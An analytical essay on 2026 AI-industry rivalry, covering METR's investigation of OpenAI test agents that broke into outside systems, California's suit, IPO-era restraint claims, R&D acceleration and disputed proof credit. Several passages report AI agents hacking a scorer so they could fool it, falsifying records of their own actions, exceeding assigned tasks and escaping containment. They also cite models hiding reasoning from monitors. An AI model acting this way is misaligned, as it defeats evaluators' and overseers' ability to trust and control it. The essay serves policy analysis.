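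METR also corrected OpenAI's account of why the models broke in. OpenAI had written that they did so to obtain test solutions, but METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it. Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They had already worked out the expected answers but believed the scorer would disqualify them for getting those answers improperly, so they broke in to find a way around that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

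Copying an answer spoils one test result, but agents that learn to fool the scorer can spoil all the results a developer relies on to decide whether a model is safe to release. METR also found that agents had experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records it evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small in scale.

The investigation weakened two other accounts. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it went beyond their assigned tasks, whereas Forlini had suggested in July that the models might not have thought of their actions as cheating. The impossible tasks show that OpenAI's incident was also partly an operational failure, so the two companies' incidents were more alike than Anthropic's list implied.

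METR could say little about OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's systems or the company's response. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

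METR also worried that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and it acknowledged that this had influenced some decisions during editing. It stood by its conclusions, and there is no reason to doubt them. But an investigator who needs to be invited back has some reason to be gentle, especially in tone and emphasis. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents, including whether a developer's planned fixes would work.

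METR told the public what the agents did, but the account of what OpenAI's staff had missed came from OpenAI itself, and nobody independent has publicly checked it.

### What rivalry did

Rivalry had little to do with the first two disclosures. Hugging Face told its users about a break-in, as companies commonly do. OpenAI then had almost no choice but to make its own disclosure, because Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI's admission came a day after it made the connection, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI would have disclosed an incident nobody else had noticed.

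In Anthropic's case, by contrast, neither the victims nor Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the three incidents. Without OpenAI's announcement, they might have stayed hidden for months or forever. The announcement led Anthropic to look for incidents and publish what it found, although it could have told the affected organizations privately. This is one of the clearest benefits of a rival's announcement in any of these cases.

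A developer that never searches its records for incidents can honestly say it knows of none, which normally gives it a reason not to look. A rival's disclosure weakens that reason because it suggests the developer is more likely to have had an incident that will come out, and because it makes admitting one less damaging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer loses 10 units of reputation if it is the first to admit an incident, 4 if a rival has already admitted one, and 20 if outsiders expose it. A developer that cares only about its reputation will be the first to admit an incident only if the chance of exposure is above 50%. After a rival has admitted one, the developer will admit its own if the chance is above 20%.

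All of this might have happened without competition. Anthropic may simply have learned of a danger and looked for it, as an airline checks its planes after another airline's crash even if the two fly different routes. The framing is stronger evidence of rivalry, because repairing a test environment doesn't require a list of favorable comparisons with OpenAI. But readers would have compared the two companies anyway, and a company that expects this has good reason to give its own account first.

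Anthropic encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. Outsiders can infer little from a developer's silence, since it may never have done a review. Publishing the number of runs it had searched would at least show that it had done one, even if it published nothing else.

### California's suit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His office had subpoenaed the company at the end of September. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. It asks for financial penalties and a court order to change the company's practices, as Katz (2026) reported in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

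Much of the complaint concerns OpenAI's assurances to users and the public. It alleges that the company repeatedly said it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state argues that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

The state also argues that OpenAI's "self-serving statements" after the incident encouraged science-fiction fantasies about rogue AI, when the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The alerts of June 27 and July 5 are the best evidence in OpenAI's own account that it was foreseeable. Staff had traced both to agents in hacking tests, and the second revealed a serious compromise. OpenAI can reply that it fixed the flaws it knew about before resuming, and that the agents then used one nobody had known of. But after seeing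 its models defeat one barrier, OpenAI had reason to expect them to try the next.

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. The company's July posts didn't include this total. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted, since a brief visit to a forbidden website and an attack on another company could each count as a loss of control. The state says it can't find out because OpenAI has answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

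*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that every major developer had found. Anthropic's disclosure helps OpenAI here, because it shows that a competitor with a reputation for caution had a similar problem. It helps more against the charge of carelessness than against the charge of misleading the public, because other companies' failures have no bearing on whether OpenAI kept any promise of constant oversight.

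Relying on the Unfair Competition Law also makes the state's task easier, because a statement can be unlawful under it if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend to. The state doesn't have to show that investors lost money or that the danger was catastrophic, as it might under the laws on securities fraud or frontier AI. Civil penalties are capped at $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how a court counted violations. A court order could matter more to OpenAI than the money.

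The suit could make developers more careful about their tests and assurances. It could also make them less willing to search for incidents, since some of the strongest evidence against OpenAI comes from its own technical report and count. A penalty for misleading assurances would carry less of this risk than a penalty for each incident OpenAI has admitted, because a developer could avoid it by being more honest rather than by searching less.

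## Warnings and pauses before the stock listings of OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, three days after California sued OpenAI. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering (IPO). OpenAI was preparing its own IPO. In the months before, leaders of both companies had warned that AI was advancing too fast to control, and both companies had delayed or withheld models. Critics suspected the companies of using fear to sell shares, or to win rules that would hold back competitors.

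### From the confidential filings to the White House accord

On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft of its prospectus, the document that describes a company and its risks to potential shareholders. OpenAI filed its draft within two weeks of this announcement. In early June Anthropic also published an essay on a coordinated slowdown, and OpenAI called for international means of slowing AI.

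According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, analysts thought listing first could be decisive, because investors might not want two such large AI offerings at once. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gave the order less weight, since Wall Street already knew both companies well. If the analysts were right, a delay or bad news that summer could be unusually expensive. In late October, Parekh's *AI* (2026) put OpenAI's listing in 2027.

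On August 14, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report revealing that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some model development. It also slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted that the companies had swapped their usual roles.

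Some of Anthropic's own findings weakened its case. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that the company had raised its ratings of two risks, though neither above "low", and had disclosed a gap in one of its automatic filters that it had missed for eleven months. Finding such a gap gives the company less reason to be sure that its other safeguards work.

In early September OpenAI said that Astra had reached the Critical level. It limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers and released the rest on September 3. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called for a slowdown that month, with support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. Axios' *Labs are begging for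 someone to slow the AI race* quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's answer: "We can't pause." He argued that China would not pause either.

On September 28, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. The White House accord followed the next day and included audits, which do not slow the race in Gan's model.

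### What each act of restraint cost

| Kind of claim | Examples | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Call for others to act | The June essays, Amodei's September appeal and November plan | Nothing, unless someone acted on it |
| Conditional offer | Anthropic would slow down if the whole industry did | Nothing until rivals accepted |
| Delay or limit | OpenAI's August pause, the slower release of Astra and the limits on its hacking abilities | Some sales and research time |
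| Cancelled release | GPT-6.1 Astra | Whatever it would have earned beyond GPT-6 Astra |

Amodei's November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was the most specific of the calls for others to act. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. These rules would be a considerable burden on Anthropic if Congress passed them. But publishing the plan was very little burden, and Bessent's position made quick acceptance unlikely.

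A conditional offer can still be useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, whether two companies stop depends heavily on each company's estimate of how likely the other is to be willing to stop. A public offer may raise that estimate, and a company that made one would be embarrassed to refuse if its rivals agreed. But Anthropic's offer included no penalty for refusing, so a company with no intention of slowing down could make the same offer.

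OpenAI's August decision was more substantial, but outsiders could not tell how much more because the company had never published a release date for Astra. The model came out 16 days after OpenAI said it was slowing the release, and the delay might have been a few days or several months. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the effort was legitimate and that more researchers would have left OpenAI without it. OpenAI's heads of safety systems and ethics had both left recently. If Freedman was right, the pause also helped OpenAI keep researchers, which offset some of what it lost by delaying.

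Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more than any of the calls for a slowdown. But customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost only what an improved model would have added for a month or two. The explanation was unflattering, though. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. A company that wanted to make a weak model sound formidable would more likely have called it too powerful than unreliable.

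### A theory of restraint made for states

*Demonstrating Restraint*, which concerns rival states, argues that sunk costs are unlikely to show that a state can be trusted. A state that plans to abuse its power has even more to gain from being trusted than a peaceful one, so it will incur them too.

The same problem can arise between companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gains 10 in goodwill by promising to slow down, and another 30 if it secretly breaks the promise while its rivals keep theirs. If it must first make a sacrifice of 12 to be believed, an honest developer would lose 2 overall and stay silent, while a dishonest one would gain 28 and make the sacrifice. Rivals who took the sacrifice as proof of honesty would then be trusting a developer that intends to break its promise.

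A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If cheating gains the dishonest developer 30 and the penalty is 40, it loses 10 when it is certain to be caught, so it does better to keep its promise. If it might not be caught, the penalty deters cheating only when the chance of getting caught is above 75%, because 75% of 40 is 30. None of the restraint claims of 2026 is known to have carried a penalty this large relative to the possible gain.

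*Demonstrating Restraint* also describes reducible costs, which the sender pays in advance and recovers by keeping its promise. A developer could, for example, put several billion dollars in escrow and get the money back only if evaluators confirmed that it had kept to an agreed pace. No developer is known to have offered this.

The theory fits companies badly in three ways. First, its "restraint" concerns how a state uses AI it already has and leaves out decisions not to build AI, whereas developers mostly promise to build or release more slowly. Second, a delay can make a model safer even if nobody believes the developer's reasons, because staff have more time for testing, while a state's sunk cost is useful mainly as a message. Third, penalties for breaking promises should work better on companies, which have to worry about courts, customers and resignations. A state with overwhelming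 power could ignore anyone who wanted to punish it.

One of the theory's problems also applies to companies. A state's intentions can change when its leaders do, and a company's can change when it gets new shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two protections against this. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. New investors therefore can't easily force Anthropic to race. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, pointed out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the arrangement protects Anthropic's restraint only as long as they want to keep it.

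### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) made its prospectus public on October 26. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages cover risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

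The length is poor evidence of candor. A company that has warned investors about a danger is harder to sue if it occurs, so lawyers have good reason to list everything. Many of Anthropic's pages covered ordinary business risks, such as its very large commitments to pay for computing power. It is more useful to compare what the company told investors with what its leaders and staff had said in public.

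| Subject | In public | In the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Amodei put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25% | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Control of advanced models | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence | Capabilities may advance faster than safety measures, and models may become harder to evaluate |
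| AI that helps build AI | Amodei's first concern when he called for a slowdown | Central to the business plan, as Mowshowitz reads it |
| Slowing down | Amodei urged the whole industry to do it | Anthropic would accept evaluators on its own, but would slow down only with the rest of the industry, by the same reading |

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic acknowledged concern about existential risk even among its own staff. The company also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, and that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

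Mowshowitz, however, found only brief, impersonal mentions of existential risk. He thought Anthropic was playing down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety so that it would look like a normal company. A shareholder who learned only that AI "could" pose existential risks would not have known that the chief executive thought the chance of extinction might be as high as one in four.

The State of AI, a news site, had predicted something like this before the filing. It argued that securities law is written as if the worst outcome were financial, so lawyers would put talk of extinction into more familiar terms. It also saw a danger in playing the risk down too far, because Hubinger had publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The warning in the prospectus is weak evidence that Anthropic is sincere, because even a cynical company in its position would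 have had to mention extinction to avoid inviting lawsuits.

The conflict is clearest over AI research itself. Amodei wanted the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building its own successors. Yet Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to complete this process, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. A person can consistently believe that a race is dangerous and that losing it would be worse. But investors were paying for the acceleration and would have reason to object if Anthropic alone gave it up.

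### How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

In its August risk report, which covered events up to July 15, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speedup of more than two times seemed "plausible".

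METR had access to both the public and private versions, and calculated from the private one that a leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it thought that the public report understated the acceleration and that Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not crossed it.

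Describing 1.97 as "less than 2" was accurate but misleading, because the uncertainty was many times larger than the difference between the two numbers. With "about 2", readers would have known that Anthropic was close to an important threshold. The understatement also helped Anthropic argue that it didn't need to pause, a position that OpenAI's announcement made more awkward four days later. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose the wording for that reason.

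METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also criticized the previous report, published in February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. To Anthropic's credit, METR could compare the two versions because the company chose to share them.

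METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, examining the acceleration in more detail and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though neither 1.3 nor 3 times would have surprised its staff.

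| Measure of acceleration since October 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment | About 2 times |
| Anthropic's combined benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speedup. On that guess, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI and at twice its old pace with it. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the speedup may be smaller in messier work.

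Readers could check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. This is plausible, because rivals could copy the ways a company uses AI in research. The reason is also convenient for a company about to sell shares, because their value depends partly on keeping such methods secret.

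This was close to what Fudenberg and Koh had recommended, an evaluator inside a company who reports how fast it is moving. METR reported that Anthropic had sped up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) presented the finding alongside the industry's appeals for restraint. The speedup and the appeals are compatible if Anthropic would slow down only with its rivals, but Amodei's appeal in September was no reason to assume that his company was already slowing down.

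### The threshold that Anthropic met in a securities filing

Anthropic changed its position on the threshold twice while investors were reading the prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the versions. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened and said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its findings and nine days before the listing, it said it had met the threshold.

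Anthropic based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this, which is sensible because a benchmark score measures research a company has already finished, so a company that waits for the scores will react too late. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not publish.

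A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its safety report on Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the company's whole research program.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. Its policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to watch for dangerous behavior by people and models, and doing more ambitious security research. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. The company gave up staff time and some convenience, but it did not give up any products.

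Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom. Oddly, such an important safety claim first appeared in an amended prospectus, where few AI researchers would look for it. The most likely explanation is that even an innocent misstatement in a prospectus can bring legal liability, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to correct the paragraph as soon as its view changed, while the risk report had no such deadline.

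### Models that staff did not want to release

Five days after Anthropic's listing, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale, and that many employees no longer believed the more powerful models could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some sources also said the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

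Outsiders could not test any of this, and the sources were anonymous. Employees who own shares might also gain if the public thinks their company has astonishing unreleased models. But many of the sources accused their own executives of losing touch with the danger, which a company would not say to promote itself.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is better evidence of what some employees believe. He left in September, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Employees who leave just before a listing usually give up any stock they have not yet earned, and someone who didn't believe the warnings would have had little reason to give it up. His departure shows that some staff are sincerely afraid, but it is weaker evidence of what the executives who stayed believe.

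The companies were also debating whether to keep their best models for internal use. This would cost them sales, so it resembles the restraint Anthropic showed with Mythos Preview. But it would not necessarily slow the race, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and METR's findings suggest that much of the acceleration comes from such use. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security, though Anthropic did not say for how long. Delaying training slows development itself, so it affects the race more directly than delaying a release.

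### Doom marketing, regulatory capture or sincere concern

Critics use the phrase "doom marketing" for warnings that advertise a product by making it sound powerful. Others accuse the companies of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that favor them. According to Axios, David Sacks made this accusation in response to Amodei's November plan. Companies would talk about danger under all three explanations, so their statements can't show which one is correct.

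| Explanation | What it predicts that the others don't |
|---|---|
| Doom marketing | Companies sound more alarmed in public than in private |
| Regulatory capture | Companies support strict rules that they can afford and smaller rivals can't |
| Sincere concern | Companies accept costs that bring them no publicity or advantage over rivals |

The August risk report is strong evidence against doom marketing as a complete explanation. Anthropic sounded less alarmed about acceleration in public than in private, and when it later disclosed that it had met its threshold, it made no separate announcement. If it believed that fear attracted investors, it also missed its best opportunity when it toned down its language about extinction in the prospectus. The charge fits some individual statements better. In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable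 of taking over the internet. The claim was dramatic, hard to check and well timed for a company about to publish its prospectus.

Anthropic's share price is also weak evidence for the critics' view. The shares closed 17% above the offering price on their first day, even as US stock indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. This shows only that 93 pages of risks did not deter buyers, who may have taken the warnings as a sign of power but may equally have ignored them and looked at revenue.

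Regulatory capture is a more plausible motive in principle. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, so it could pay for mandatory assessments that would ruin a small competitor. A waiting period that applied equally to everyone would also keep the leading company ahead. But when Amodei proposed letting the government block training, the same administration had forced two of Anthropic's models offline only a few months earlier. A company seeking protection from competitors would take a considerable risk by giving more power to officials who had already used their power against it. Anthropic may have thought that a law with clear procedures would protect it better than the improvised controls of June. That motive would be selfish, but it would not be an attempt at capture.

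OpenAI's lobbying suggests that the company wanted fewer obligations, whatever its leaders said about the need for restraint. This explanation is simpler than the usual one, that OpenAI sought regulatory capture. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A large company seeking capture should welcome audits, which it can afford more easily than a startup can. OpenAI may have preferred national rules to a different set in each state, but until national rules exist, its opposition leaves developers with less outside scrutiny.

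Critics have also linked Anthropic's weakening commitments to its rising valuation. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, had already cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in 2024 and to 1.7 in 2025. This pattern suggests a connection, but Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that almost any policy change would have coincided with a higher valuation.

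There is some modest evidence that the companies are sincere. OpenAI gave up a release for an embarrassing reason, and Anthropic delayed training without publicizing it at the time. Neither decision did enough harm to the business to show what the company would do if safety threatened its competitive position. Anthropic's decision in November to pause the general release of new advanced models could become a harder test. As a listed company, it now has to publish its revenue every quarter, so outsiders will have a better idea of what the pause costs, and shareholders will be able to complain about it.

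## Mathematical results announced in competition

Outsiders could check very little of what OpenAI and Anthropic said about danger and restraint before their stock listings. Mathematics is different because outsiders can check a published proof. When a result is not in dispute, it is easier to see how rivalry affects when companies publish and who gets the credit.

### Gold medals at the 2025 Olympiad

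The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for high school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a score of 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal that year. It mattered who did the grading, because one point less would have meant silver.

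The contest's coordinators graded DeepMind's answers, using the same guidelines as for the students. OpenAI had three former medalists grade its model's proofs and finalized each score only when all three agreed. OpenAI also posted the proofs so that other mathematicians could judge them. A DeepMind researcher objected that nobody could claim a medal without being graded under the official guidelines, which were not public.

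The organizers had asked AI companies to hold their results until July 28, about a week after the closing ceremony, so that the students would get the attention. OpenAI announced on July 19, shortly after the ceremony. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company had not joined the official process, and that the one organizer he spoke to had asked it to wait only until the ceremony ended. DeepMind announced on July 21 and said it had permission to do so before July 28.

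OpenAI announced its result two days before DeepMind, which had better evidence because it waited for official grading. A company that waits for grading risks announcing second. DeepMind would probably have waited longer if OpenAI had also waited.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. A solver can win by proving that this never happens or by finding a case where it does, which may include a smooth outside force pushing the fluid. The Euler equations are a simpler version without viscosity, the fluid's internal friction.

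Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, was working on these equations with Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. Both described the work as personal. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. On August 15, 2026, they found a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. Buckmaster said they had hoped to spend weeks making the AI-written proof readable.

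On September 1, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the company then had a new internal model work on all the open problems. Nearly 100 agents found a blowup for the Euler equations without force in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 found a blowup with a smooth force on September 5, about 88 hours after the effort began.

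The rumor was exaggerated, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI responded by trying the problems itself, whereas in models of entry deterrence a rival that believes it is too late stays out. Altman wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too" (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). OpenAI also had a much stronger model to try out and would probably have attempted these problems soon anyway. Still, this case provides the clearest evidence of any here that news about a rival changed what a developer did, because the developer said so itself.

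OpenAI's work in turn affected the timing of Buckmaster and Alpöge's publication. They released their Euler result on September 7, the night before OpenAI's announcement. Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, wrote that external events had made them release it far earlier than planned. Buckmaster apologized for the quality of the papers.

The two sides disagree about what OpenAI proposed when it contacted the pair on September 6. OpenAI says it offered a concurrent release and a joint announcement that would recognize the pair's priority. Buckmaster says OpenAI proposed either that the pair publish their Euler result a day before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result, or that he alone write up OpenAI's result. He declined both, though the releases followed the order and timing of the first. He also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, twice pushed to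 remove Alpöge as an author and complained that Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had benefited from drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex. He was suspicious because almost nobody else he knew of was trying to produce a blowup with a smooth force. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models.

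OpenAI's agents could have found the shared approach without seeing anyone's private drafts. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed it over several years, and Quanta Magazine reported that both teams relied heavily on their work. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI had assigned some of them the versions of the problem that allow a force. OpenAI's Euler result, which needed no force, also went beyond what the pair had proved. But none of this settles what was in the training data, and only OpenAI has the records. Buckmaster wrote that he was not accusing anyone and called for an independent investigation.

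In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that solutions to the unforced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the unforced Euler equations. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) described both results as heavily AI-assisted and said that the Navier–Stokes paper still needed work to be properly written.

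| Equations | Blowup with a smooth outside force | Blowup with no outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | Buckmaster and Alpöge, September 7 | OpenAI, September 8, then Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu in November |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, September 8 | Buckmaster and Alpöge, November |

OpenAI was therefore first to solve the prize problem. The pair's later result is stronger because their fluid blows up without an external force. A sensible account would credit Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa first, then both OpenAI and the pair. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

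### Two proofs in four hours

On November 23, Anthropic published a proof that VP is different from VNP, and OpenAI published its own later that day. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports a gap of 3 hours and 47 minutes.

VP and VNP are classes of algebraic calculations. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that they differ, and the standard test case is the permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers. To calculate it, you multiply n entries, one from each row and column, and add up the products for every possible choice. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half the products, but it can be calculated with shortcuts in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Valiant's conjecture implies that the permanent has no such shortcut.

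Both companies proved that no fixed power is enough. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives their exact bounds. Anthropic's bound, which came first and is slightly stronger, implies that the power must grow at least in proportion to the cube root of log n. OpenAI's implies that it must grow at least in proportion to the fourth root of log n.

OpenAI almost certainly had its proof before it saw Anthropic's. It published about 440,000 lines of formal code, and in September its Astra model had needed 17 hours just to formalize and check the Navier–Stokes proof. Most likely OpenAI had a finished or nearly finished result and published it once Anthropic did, since a release at a random time in the 30 days around Anthropic's would have had only about a 1% chance of falling within 3 hours and 47 minutes of it.

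The computer scientist Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar, but *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reported differences in some key steps. Models that learned from the same literature could easily arrive at similar ideas, so the resemblance is poor evidence of copying.

### What a checked proof leaves out

As with OpenAI's August results, the computer check establishes that the reasoning has no gaps, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Neither step shows how much people helped. Buckmaster wrote that OpenAI's researchers first told him they had simply given the model the problem. OpenAI's published account describes much more guidance, with staff choosing easier problems first, moving agents around, giving them the Euler solution and passing useful ideas between groups. For the VP and VNP result, Anthropic listed Claude as the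 only author. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers had helped with the presentation.

Scientists in a dispute over credit usually exaggerate their own part, but an AI company has reason to play down its staff's part, because a result the model found alone is better advertising. Claims that people did very little therefore deserve the most skepticism.

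A correct proof also doesn't show how many attempts failed. The companies have been fairly open about this. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) disclosed in August that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it also announced progress on a related problem. OpenAI reported that its September agents produced about 300 billion tokens of output across all the problems they tried, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. More than half went to other problems, including the Euler equations. OpenAI had not given a total for its ten August results.

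The exact cost is unclear, but OpenAI's executives told reporters that solving Navier–Stokes had cost "millions of dollars" and that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. If that price covers only the Navier–Stokes work, the whole effort would have been priced at about $35 million at the same rate per token. In August, the company had advertised ten solutions for roughly $2,000. Readers could not have inferred this difference in cost from the proofs alone.

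### Priority and preannouncement

In science, whoever publishes first usually gets most of the credit, which gives researchers a reason to hurry, as a product preannouncement does. But a company can preannounce a product while keeping the details secret, and it may gain from promising something it doesn't have. A mathematician has to publish the whole proof to get the credit, so bluffing soon fails and rivals learn the method.

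Hints are also riskier in science. Mathematicians who let slip that they are close to a solution may attract competitors, and an AI developer can now put thousands of agents on the problem the same day.

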